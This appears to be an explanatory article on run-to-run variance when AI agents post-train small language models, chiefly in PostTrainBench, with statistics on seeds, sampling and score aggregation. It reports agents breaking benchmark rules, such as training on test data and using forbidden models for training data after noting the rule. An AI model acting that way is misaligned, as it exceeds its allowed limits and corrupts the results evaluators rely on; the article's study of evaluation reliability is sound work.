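# Run-to-run variance when scoring models trained by AI agents

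## What is being scored when an AI agent trains a model?

In a new kind of AI evaluation, an AI agent receives a small language model and instructions to train it, and evaluators test the trained model to measure what the agent can do. An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools, manages the text the model has in view and runs the loop in which it acts. If the same agent receives the same request twice, the two trained models will usually score differently. This run-to-run variance, the variation between the results of repeated attempts at the same task under the same conditions, is a particular difficulty for this kind of evaluation.

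An agent run is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the delivered model. Its trajectory is the sequence of everything the agent wrote and everything its environment returned. The artifact is what the agent hands over at the end, here a trained model or the code that trains it. A configuration is a fixed combination of agent, task, starting model, budget and instructions, which evaluators can run repeatedly.

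### From the prompt to a score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measures whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage in which developers turn a "base" model, good only at continuing text, into one that follows instructions. It pairs each of four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with each of seven tests, so every agent faces 28 configurations. For each configuration, the agent has ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

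The agent receives a prompt that specifies the base model and the target test, with an instruction to get the best performance it can. It receives no training data, starter code or suggested method. The agent may search the internet and run the supplied evaluation script at any time. It must not train on the test's questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or fine-tune any model except the assigned one. It must save its best model in a set folder by the deadline.

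Rank and colleagues print a condensed trajectory in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent tried the base model on 20 problems and got none right. It looked for a dataset of coding exercises on the web and wrote a training script that filtered out any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. The first training job, on 203,178 examples, was only 38% done when a timeout killed it after 5 hours and 43 minutes. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a job, fixed a missing file that kept the model from loading, and measured a score of 28.7%. It then ran a last job on up to 30,000 examples and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3%. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes.

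A separate process then scores the submission. A program can check the answers on five of the tests. For the other two, creative writing and health advice, the language model GPT-5-mini grades the replies. A second agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from the run and judges whether test data went into the training and whether the submitted model was derived from the assigned base model. If it finds a violation, the run gets the base model's score.

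These resets are common enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper, received 12 contamination flags in 84 runs. A run recorded at the base model's level may therefore reflect a broken rule rather than a lack of skill at training, and nobody can tell which from an average score.

The evaluation script uses the target test itself, so an agent can choose between its checkpoints (saved states of the model during or after training) using the same questions that later decide its score. This will tend to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a larger related benchmark for models that handle images, sound and video, instead gives agents feedback on development data and scores the frozen submission on held-out questions. It allows eight GPUs and 24 hours per attempt, repeats each pairing three times, and likewise resets the runs that its audit catches.

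### How 28 scores become one

For each test, Rank and colleagues first average the agent's scores over the four base models. Call this average Aᵢ for test i. Let Bᵢ be the average of the untrained base models, and Iᵢ that of the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' own developers post-trained. The overall score is then

wᵢ = 1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ)

Score = Σ wᵢAᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A test counts for more when official post-training raised scores on it only a little. The official versions scored 27.5 points higher than the base models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 83.5 points higher on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL. The averages below, in per cent, come from Rank and colleagues' March 2026 paper.

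| Test | Subject | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 22.7 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 22.5 |
| HealthBench-Easy | health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 18.4 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 10.6 |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 9.4 |
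| ArenaHard-Writing | creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| BFCL | function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | |

In the March results, BFCL accounted for more than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's gain over the untrained models, even though it has the smallest weight of the seven benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the aggregate as reflecting broad post-training competence, which seems a little generous for these results.

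It is also unclear how much of any gain is new ability. Base models often fail these tests because they put the answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach the 30% range mostly by teaching format and instruction-following. Without any training, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises the base models' score from 7.5% to 18.1%. But this does not explain every gain. Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.5% on HumanEval with such examples, while Claude Opus 4.5 measured 37.3% after training it.

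The score applies to the whole configuration, and changing the scaffold alone can change it. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. Its score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and from 19.7 to 23.4 with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2 for GPT-5.4 with Codex and no such procedures, three points below Yu and colleagues' 23.2 for what looks like nearly the same set-up. The GPUs differed, and perhaps the settings did too. Some of the gap could also be run-to-run variance, but the two averages alone aren't enough to tell.

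### What has changed since March 2026

The version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, up from 23.2%. The official models still score 51.1%. The maintainers have also revised the benchmark, so newer scores are not quite comparable with older ones.

According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), under the official procedure for version 1.1, any submitted model that does worse than its base model receives the base model's score, whether or not the agent broke a rule. The March results had no such general floor. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, averaged 14.8% on GSM8K, where the untrained models got 20.4%. The floor makes variance harder to study because it hides how badly the worst runs went, raises the average and narrows the spread.

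Version 1.2, which *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses, has six tests and omits function calling (BFCL). AIME now carries 24.48% of the weight, which matches its March weight if BFCL is removed and the other weights are scaled up in proportion. Reweighting the March results the same way lowers Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.2 to about 18.9 and puts GPT-5.4, fourth in March, ahead of it at about 19.4. The untrained models with worked examples in the prompt also score about 19.4, and the official versions about 48.4. A score of 23 on version 1.2 would therefore be a better result than the 23.2 in March.

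PostTrainBench-Lite is a smaller variant of PostTrainBench that follows a set-up from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and the tests it went through. It has 12 pairings of model and test instead of 28, allows five hours for each, and compares each trained model with both its base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart.

### Why the trained model needs a test of its own

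An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it cannot do a particular harmful thing. The evidence is the system's failed attempts, so the argument depends on elicitation, which is evaluators' effort to draw out everything the system can do.

An agent that cannot do a harmful task may still be able to collect data and train a second model that can, just as a programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that plays it very well. The obvious way to gather evidence of inability is to give the agent the task and watch it fail. If a developer tests only the agent's direct answers, however, the inability argument doesn't cover the models the agent can train, so those models have to go through the same tests.

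PostTrainBench gives some support to the worry, though in harmless subjects. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's instruction-tuned version gets 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official release. The comparison favors an agent with a single target, because the official models have to be good at many things, but a single target may be all that a misuser needs. There is reason for caution about the 89%, since PostTrainBench reports that the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data, apparently because the dataset's public copy labels them as training data. The paper also concedes that its judge can miss violations. The result does show an agent building a narrow skill into another model within ten hours and without human help. It doesn't show an agent exceeding its own abilities, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max can presumably call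 functions better than a model of 4 billion parameters.

A low score is also weak evidence that the agent could not have done better under other conditions. Someone who wanted a dangerous model would have no reason to follow the benchmark's rules, and could start from an instruction-tuned model, have a stronger model write the training data, or rent more than one GPU. Many agents also stopped long before their ten-hour limit; Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped after two or three hours.

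### The spread of the runs and the uncertainty of their average

One agent run is not enough to establish what a configuration produces. Suppose evaluators run the same configuration four times and the resulting models score 20, 20, 28 and 32 (invented numbers). The mean is 25.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs lie from the mean. The four distances are −5, −5, 3 and 7, and their squares add up to 108. Dividing by three gives 36, and the square root of 36 is the standard deviation, 6. The divisor is one fewer than the number of runs because calculating the mean from the same four scores uses up one degree of freedom. When the scores come from repeated agent runs of one configuration, the result is the run-to-run standard deviation.

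Another four runs would give another mean, and the standard error estimates how much such means would scatter around the long-run average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 6 / √4 = 3.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For four runs and 95% confidence, the usual multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is 25 ± 9.5, or roughly 15.5 to 34.5. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly drew four new independent runs and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run average, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

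More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same. After 100 runs with the same mean and spread, the standard error would be 0.6 and the interval about 23.8 to 26.2. The evaluators would then know the average quite precisely, but about one run in eight would still produce a model that scores above 32. If trained models became dangerous at a score of 32, the narrow interval around 25 would not show that a single run was safe.

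Published tables often print a "±" that could mean either the standard deviation or the standard error. Rank and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 23.2 ± 1.8, where 1.8 is the standard deviation over three repeats; the standard error would be about 1.0. Each repeat is a weighted average over all 28 configurations, in which good and bad runs partly cancel, so the 1.8 doesn't show how much two models from the same configuration may differ.

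## Why do identical runs produce different models?

Random variation arises while the agent works, while its training job runs and while evaluators score the finished model. The agent's choices come first and determine what the later stages train and score.

### Randomness in the agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. A higher temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so two runs with the same input should in theory be identical.

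Runs with the same setup are not identical in practice, because computers round the numbers they add. The same sum can come out slightly differently if the additions happen in another order, and that order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the agent generates. Yuan and colleagues, and Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, traced these causes in 2025. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured their effect on agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

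The experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub where automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. Three models with public weights each ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at the temperature their developers suggest and at 0. Each of these 12 combinations ran ten times on all 500 problems, producing 60,000 trajectories. The share of solved problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the combination. The standard deviations over the ten runs, in percentage points, were as follows:

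| Model | Scaffold | At the suggested temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The spread was no smaller at temperature 0. Some of the standard deviations were larger, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increase may be noise. The average changed for one model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of the problems with nano-agent at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Evaluators who choose temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore weaken the agent without making its results more repeatable.

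The standard deviation of 1.5 points is for an average over 500 problems. If the problems vary independently, the result on a single problem has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points, where the maximum for a pass-or-fail result is 50. Repeated attempts also show large variation on single problems. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of the problems at least once and 15.5% every time, so it had mixed results on 37.4% of them. One PostTrainBench configuration is comparable to a single problem rather than to the average of 500.

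*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compares runs with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after the first attempt has failed. The first attempts in the two conditions are therefore repeats of each other. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail with one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another.

### From a different token to a different training set

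Once two runs differ in one token, the model computes every later token from different text. Bjarnason and colleagues found that trajectories typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The reasoning in both runs was identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the relevant class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

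Most early differences are probably harmless, since two agents can word a plan differently and then carry out the same plan. One pair of runs shows that a tiny difference can decide the outcome, but not how often it does. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer trajectories to vary more, which is plausible but which they did not test. An agent that can measure its own progress may recover from a bad start.

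An agent's early choices when training a model include the training data. In the HumanEval run described earlier, a different search phrase could have led Claude Opus 4.5 to a different dataset. Claude also set its first training job to go through the data twice, which would have taken almost 15 hours at the speed in the log. A smaller number in the training command could have saved most of the time lost to that failed job.

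The training method can also change. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates, in 33% of its tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all of the model's weights in about 66% of cases, while GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, which needs less computation and trains only a small set of added weights. Each agent's percentages combine runs on different tasks with repeated runs of the same task, so only part of the variation is between identical runs.

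In long runs, shortening the conversation is another source of variation, which Bjarnason and colleagues excluded by using scaffolds that never do it. When a trajectory grows longer than the text a model can take in, most scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary, and the agent no longer sees anything the summary omits. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but at about hour seven it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. If the summary had kept the rule, the agent might have trained on different data.

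Conditions outside the agent also change from run to run. Search results and online datasets change, and a busy machine can make a training job miss its deadline. The company that hosts a model can alter the software behind it at any time, so *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) counts any such changes as part of the variation it reports. A provider's safety filter ended three of the 32 Claude Opus 5.5 runs scored in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), although the task, making scientific programs faster, was harmless. The agent's score is 59.4 if those three runs count as zero and 65.6 if they are excluded. Tests of dangerous capabilities would presumably set off such filters more often.

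The combined effect is large enough to turn success into failure on many machine-learning tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) gave GPT-5 up to 256 attempts at each of 555 tasks in which an agent has to improve on a working baseline. GPT-5 always succeeded on 175 tasks, sometimes on 185, and never on 195, including 72 where it produced no valid solution. The 185 range from tasks with one success in 256 attempts to tasks with one failure, so fewer than 185 had close to even odds. Some attempts were also lost to timeouts and unstable machines.

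### Randomness in training

Two agent runs that deliver exactly the same data and training script can still produce different models. Training software gives any new weights random starting values, shuffles the examples, and in many recipes switches off random parts of the network at each step. It generates these random choices from a number called the training seed. Rounding on the GPU adds a little more variation, even with a fixed seed.

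*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) showed that changing only the seeds can shift a model's score by several points. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 2,100 times on four text-classification datasets. They varied only the seed for the order of the examples and the seed for the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. On SST, a set of film reviews with 67,000 training examples to RTE's 2,500, it was 0.28 points. On the three smaller datasets, some runs produced models that did little better than always giving the most common answer.

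The two seeds mattered about equally. Among the RTE trainings with the same starting weights, the standard deviation was still 6.6, and among those with the same data order it was 6.7. Fixing either seed left more than 90% of the variance. Most of the variation apparently came from how the two seeds combined. An order of examples that worked well with one set of starting weights could work badly with another.

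In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of randomness. On five tasks, including image recognition and text classification with BERT, they trained 200 models for each source, holding the others fixed. Changing which examples were used for training and testing caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) caused, on average, as much variance as the starting weights.

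In this older work, hyperparameter search comes closest to the effect of an agent. An AI agent chooses the data and the method as well as the hyperparameters, so its choices should matter more than those of a search program that adjusts only a few numbers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran into the same problem with a current model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were fine-tuning a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and had repeatedly built new training sets without raising its accuracy. They then ran one training recipe three times with different seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

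The paper describes the variation from training as roughly twice the test's sampling error, which it gives as ±3.4 points. This comparison is loose because ±3.4 appears to be half the width of a 95% interval, not a standard deviation. If so, the standard error from test sampling is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. Three training runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation across seeds precisely, and the paper's 95% interval for it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

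The weak model scored low partly because it left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three models reasoned in Greek equally reliably, and the typical length of their reasoning varied little. The same three training runs therefore look very noisy when measured by score but quite stable when measured by reasoning language. PostTrainBench scores are likely to be noisy too, since they also depend heavily on answer format.

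Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model generates its own training data. The Claude agents in PostTrainBench used a variant called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. An early lucky answer can therefore change what the model writes in the next round, and the differences can build up. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that variance in older forms of reinforcement learning made claimed improvements hard to interpret. PostTrainBench did not measure how much variance reinforcement learning adds when an agent runs the training.

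### Randomness in scoring

A test has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and its errors are independent, the standard error from the choice of questions is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The 37.3% that Claude Opus 4.5 measured on 150 HumanEval problems has a binomial standard error of 3.9 points, and a score of 25% on the 448 questions of GPQA has a standard error of 2.0 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points. Bouthillier and colleagues checked the binomial formula on three classification tasks and found that it matched the variance from redrawing the data reasonably well, which suggests that much of that variance came from small test sets.

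When every model answers the same questions, part of this luck is common to all of them. It shifts all their scores together, so it doesn't make repeated runs differ, and running the agent more times won't average it out.

The trained model's answers can also vary, for the same reasons that the agent's do. If a language model grades those answers, it may grade the same answer differently each time.

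The check for rule-breaking can cause much larger differences in score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 on BFCL, the function-calling test, over three repeats, with a standard deviation of 50.8. Because scores range from 0 to 100, one repeat must have scored about 89 and the other two close to 1.5, the score of the untrained models. This agent often trained on BFCL's test data, so resets by the judge probably explain much of the gap, though failed training jobs would produce the same pattern.

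When an agent breaks a rule, the same artifact could score 89 or 1.5 depending on whether the judge detects the violation, a difference that comes from the scoring rather than the agent's behaviour. *MMPostTrainBench* reports an audit of only one of the three attempts per pairing, so any of the other two that broke a rule may have kept their scores.

### How the variances add up

A simple model separates these sources:

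score = μ + A + T + S

Here μ is the configuration's long-run average score. Each agent run delivers a recipe, meaning the data, code and settings for the final training. The agent effect, A, is the difference between μ and the average score this recipe would get if someone trained it many times. The training effect, T, is the difference between that average and the true performance of the one model the training produced. The scoring effect, S, is the difference between that model's true performance and its measured score. The statistical model is "nested" because each training belongs to one agent run and each scoring to one trained model.

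Because each effect is a deviation from the average at its own level, the three are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(score) = σ_A² + σ_T² + σ_S²

Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points for the agent, 3 for training and 1 for scoring (invented numbers). The variances are 25, 9 and 1, which add up to 35, so the run-to-run standard deviation is √35, or about 5.9. Removing all the scoring noise would only lower it to about 5.8.

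Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the variances they measured cannot simply be added. They varied one source while holding the others at particular values, so sources that interact, like the two BERT seeds, are counted more than once or not at all. This does not contradict the formula, because the nested model includes everything that happens within the final training in T as a whole.

The variances add regardless of how the scores are distributed, but the standard deviation describes the scores of some configurations poorly. If most runs score around 30 and a few score zero, hardly any run is about one standard deviation from the average.

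### Which experiment measures which effect

Evaluators can estimate the three variances by repeating the process from different points.

| What evaluators repeat | What they hold fixed | Variance between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent run | the configuration | σ_A² + σ_T² + σ_S² |
| The training of one delivered recipe, with new seeds | data, code and settings | σ_T² + σ_S² |
| The scoring of one artifact | the trained model | σ_S² |

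Subtracting the second row from the first gives the agent's share of the variance, and subtracting the third from the second gives training's share. A single recipe may be unusually fragile or stable, so it's better to retrain several. Rescoring with the same questions leaves out the variance from the choice of questions. To measure that, evaluators need new questions or the formula above.

Liu and colleagues ran the first and the last of these experiments, but their agents produced faster programs rather than trained models, so the results include no variation from training. Timing the same finished programs again moved an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points. Across complete new runs, the standard deviation of the score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. If the 1.5 points is also a standard deviation, scoring accounts for 36% of the variance for GPT-6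 Astra and 12% for Hy4-Preview. These shares are very rough because each agent had only three runs.

Retraining a recipe does not capture every effect of training luck, because luck also affects the agent's decisions. If an early job goes badly, the agent may change its data or method, and in the nested model that change counts as part of A. Agents also train several models and submit the one that did best, so the submitted model is a lucky draw from its recipe, and new trainings of that recipe will on average score lower. To measure the training effect, evaluators should compare the new trainings with each other and exclude the submitted model.

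Anyone measuring run-to-run variance also has to make sure that the seed changes between runs. Many agents in PostTrainBench wrote their scripts around Hugging Face's Trainer, which uses seed 42 unless the script sets another. Rerunning such a script will mostly show the effect of rounding on the GPU. That may be why Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, whose agents tuned a predictor of flight delays, found that rerunning a delivered file changed its score by only about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

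### What a fixed seed hides

Developers often fix the seed so that they can reproduce a result, which helps with debugging but does not make the recipe more reliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got 76.2 with seed 42 and 68.7 with seed 43 from the same recipe. If they had always used one of those seeds, they would have taken its score for the recipe's normal result and not learned how much the score can vary.

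A seed can even give unusually good results on several tasks. Dodge and colleagues found one set of starting weights that gave the best average on two of their four datasets, the second best on another and the third best on the last. A developer who used that seed for every task would consistently overestimate how well the method works.

Averaging over many training runs doesn't remove error from a random choice that all the runs share. Bouthillier and colleagues studied the common practice of choosing hyperparameters once and then training many models with them. The average converges on the performance of those particular settings, which may differ from the average performance of the whole procedure when it is repeated from the start. They found that varying everything else, not just the starting weights, brings the estimate closer to the whole procedure's average, with about 1/51 of the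 compute needed to repeat the full search each time.

Fixing the seed is less of a problem across complete agent runs. If the agents choose different data, the same seed shuffles different examples, so the random effect of training still varies. Fixing the seed matters most when evaluators retrain a single recipe. Ten trainings with the same seed sample that random effect only once, so if the result is unlucky, all ten models will be bad.

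## How much do scores vary in the studies that repeated their runs?

Complete agent runs are expensive, so evaluators often run each configuration only once or three times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of theirs 52 times. They could afford to because the job was small, with a list price of $0.45 to $1.34 per run. With that many runs, their estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation is unusually precise. But their agents trained a conventional statistical model, so it is unclear how well the estimate applies to agents that train language models.

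### One small task, 52 runs per agent

The agents received a working program that trains a flight-delay predictor with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The predictor uses eight facts about a US flight, such as its carrier, route and departure time, to predict whether it will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could rewrite the program and try up to 40 versions, running each for at most two minutes. The agent had 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and another 100,000 from 2006 for checking its progress. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the final version on a million other flights from 2006, which no agent had seen.

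The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The agents' starting program scored 0.7148.

The experiment tested six agents, combining three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), over 312 runs. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. Their run-to-run standard deviations ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125, with a median of 0.0107. Every agent's standard deviation was therefore larger than the gap between the best and worst averages, and comparisons of a few runs often put the weaker agent ahead. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules. Including them raises the median standard deviation to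 0.0133.

The spread is also large compared with how much the agents improved the predictor. The average improvement was about 0.026, and the standard deviation was about 40% of that. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of an average agent's runs will improve the predictor by less than 0.015 or by more than 0.037. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in all three scaffolds raised the average score by 0.0091, less than one standard deviation.

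With about 50 runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 0.0107 is roughly 0.0090 to 0.0133. With three runs, the interval is much wider, from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate.

Almost all of this variation came from the agents. With a million test flights, each score has a standard error of about 0.0005, and rerunning a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002. The larger of these accounts for about 0.2% of the variance.

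The methods the agents tried seem to explain part of the difference between runs. Among runs of the same agent, those that used more processor time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two orders match exactly). The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their processor time all tried the full 40 versions, but with methods that needed less computation. The correlation doesn't prove that more computation would have helped, since an agent whose search is going well may continue with models that need more of it.

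The run-to-run standard deviation depends on the test as well as on the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007. The standard deviation fell to about half, from 0.0107 to 0.0060, but the average improvement fell to a third, so the runs varied more relative to the improvement. A run that did well on the 2006 flights did not reliably do well on the 2007 flights (the rank correlation within an agent was 0.38).

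### Why language models may behave differently

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka expect the same phenomena on other tasks, but not necessarily of the same size. There are several reasons to expect more variation when an agent trains a language model.

XGBoost produces nearly the same model every time the same program runs on the same data, at least when the seed is fixed. Language models are less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek-reasoning models with different seeds, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so randomness in training could be a substantial part of the total variation in scores.

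Second, 40 short experiments give an agent many chances to recover from a bad idea. The agent that trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval completed only two training jobs in more than nine hours and lost most of its time to a third job.

Third, total failure was rare on the flight task. All 312 runs delivered a working program, and every run that kept to the rules improved on the starting program, though the weakest gained only 0.0007. With the larger GLM-5.3, four of 156 runs delivered a program that crashed or otherwise failed during scoring, and two returned the starting program unchanged. A language model can fail in more ways. It may not load, or it may answer in the wrong format and score close to zero, in which case the scores may form two separate groups.

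The agent's share of the variance is harder to predict. Chance variation in training matters more for language models, but the agent also has more decisions to make because it has to find the data.

### Three runs of PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues ran ten of the 22 entries in their main results three times and the other twelve only once because of the cost. One pass through all 28 configurations with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees, plus up to $840 for GPUs.

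For the overall score, the "±" is the standard deviation over the three passes. It is 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and across the ten entries it ranges from 0.8 for GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort to 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates from three runs would differ about this much by chance even if the true spread were the same for all ten, so the range doesn't show that some agents are more consistent than others. If the true spread is the same, the best estimate of it is the square root of the average squared standard deviation, which is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.7.

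The single tests look far less stable. Claude Opus 4.6 has 41.0 ± 19.3 on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, and 24.7 ± 13.1 on HumanEval. The extreme case is GPT-5.1 Codex Max on function calling, with 30.8 ± 50.8, although its overall score is 19.7 ± 2.5. (At least one copy of the paper shows ±8.3 beside the same overall score in a comparison of reasoning settings. The running times in that table are impossible, so this is probably a copying error.)

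### Why averages are steadier than their parts

The published weights show how much steadier the overall score becomes by averaging over 28 agent runs. Let wᵢ be the weight of test i, with all weights adding up to 1, and let σᵢⱼ be the run-to-run standard deviation for test i and base model j. Each of the four base models gets a quarter of the test's weight. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the overall score is

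√( Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ / 4)² σᵢⱼ² )

Suppose every configuration had the same standard deviation σ. The squares of the seven published weights add up to 0.169, so the overall score's standard deviation would be σ × √(0.169 / 4), or about 0.21σ. The combined estimate of 2.5 points for the overall score would then correspond to about 12 points for a single configuration.

The weights dampen the noise further because they are small where scores can move a long way. Function calling has the lowest weight, so even wild swings on it change the total rather little. For Claude Opus 4.6, the contributions are as follows:

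| Test | Weight | Published ± | Weight × ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.227 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 0.225 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 0.184 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.106 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 19.3 | 1.8 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 0.090 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.075 | 17.8 | 1.3 |

The next step depends on what the ± for a single test means. Rank and colleagues describe it as a standard deviation over three runs but don't explain how they combined the four base models. They may have averaged the four scores in each run and taken the standard deviation of the three averages. In that case, the last column gives an overall standard deviation of 3.2 (the root of the sum of squares). Or they may have calculated a standard deviation for each base model and averaged the four. Averaging four independent scores halves their standard deviation, so the overall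 standard deviation would then be about 1.6. The published figure is 1.8.

The same calculation for GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives 4.7 under the first reading and 2.3 under the second, against a published 2.5. The second reading therefore seems to fit both agents better. Over all ten entries, however, the published spreads combine to 2.5, which is between the 3.5 expected under the first reading and the 1.8 expected under the second, so the weights alone do not show which reading is correct.

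The ± of 50.8 cannot be the standard deviation of all 12 function-calling runs, because 12 scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 30.8 have a standard deviation of at most about 46. Under the first reading, one pass must have averaged about 89 over all four base models and the other two about 1.5. It is very unlikely that all four runs in one pass would succeed and the other eight would all fail, unless the runs within a pass had something in common, such as the way the judge audited them. The second reading is more plausible, because it only requires each base model to have had one good run out of three, in any of the passes. Under either reading, about four of the 12 runs did very well and the rest did no better than an untrained model.

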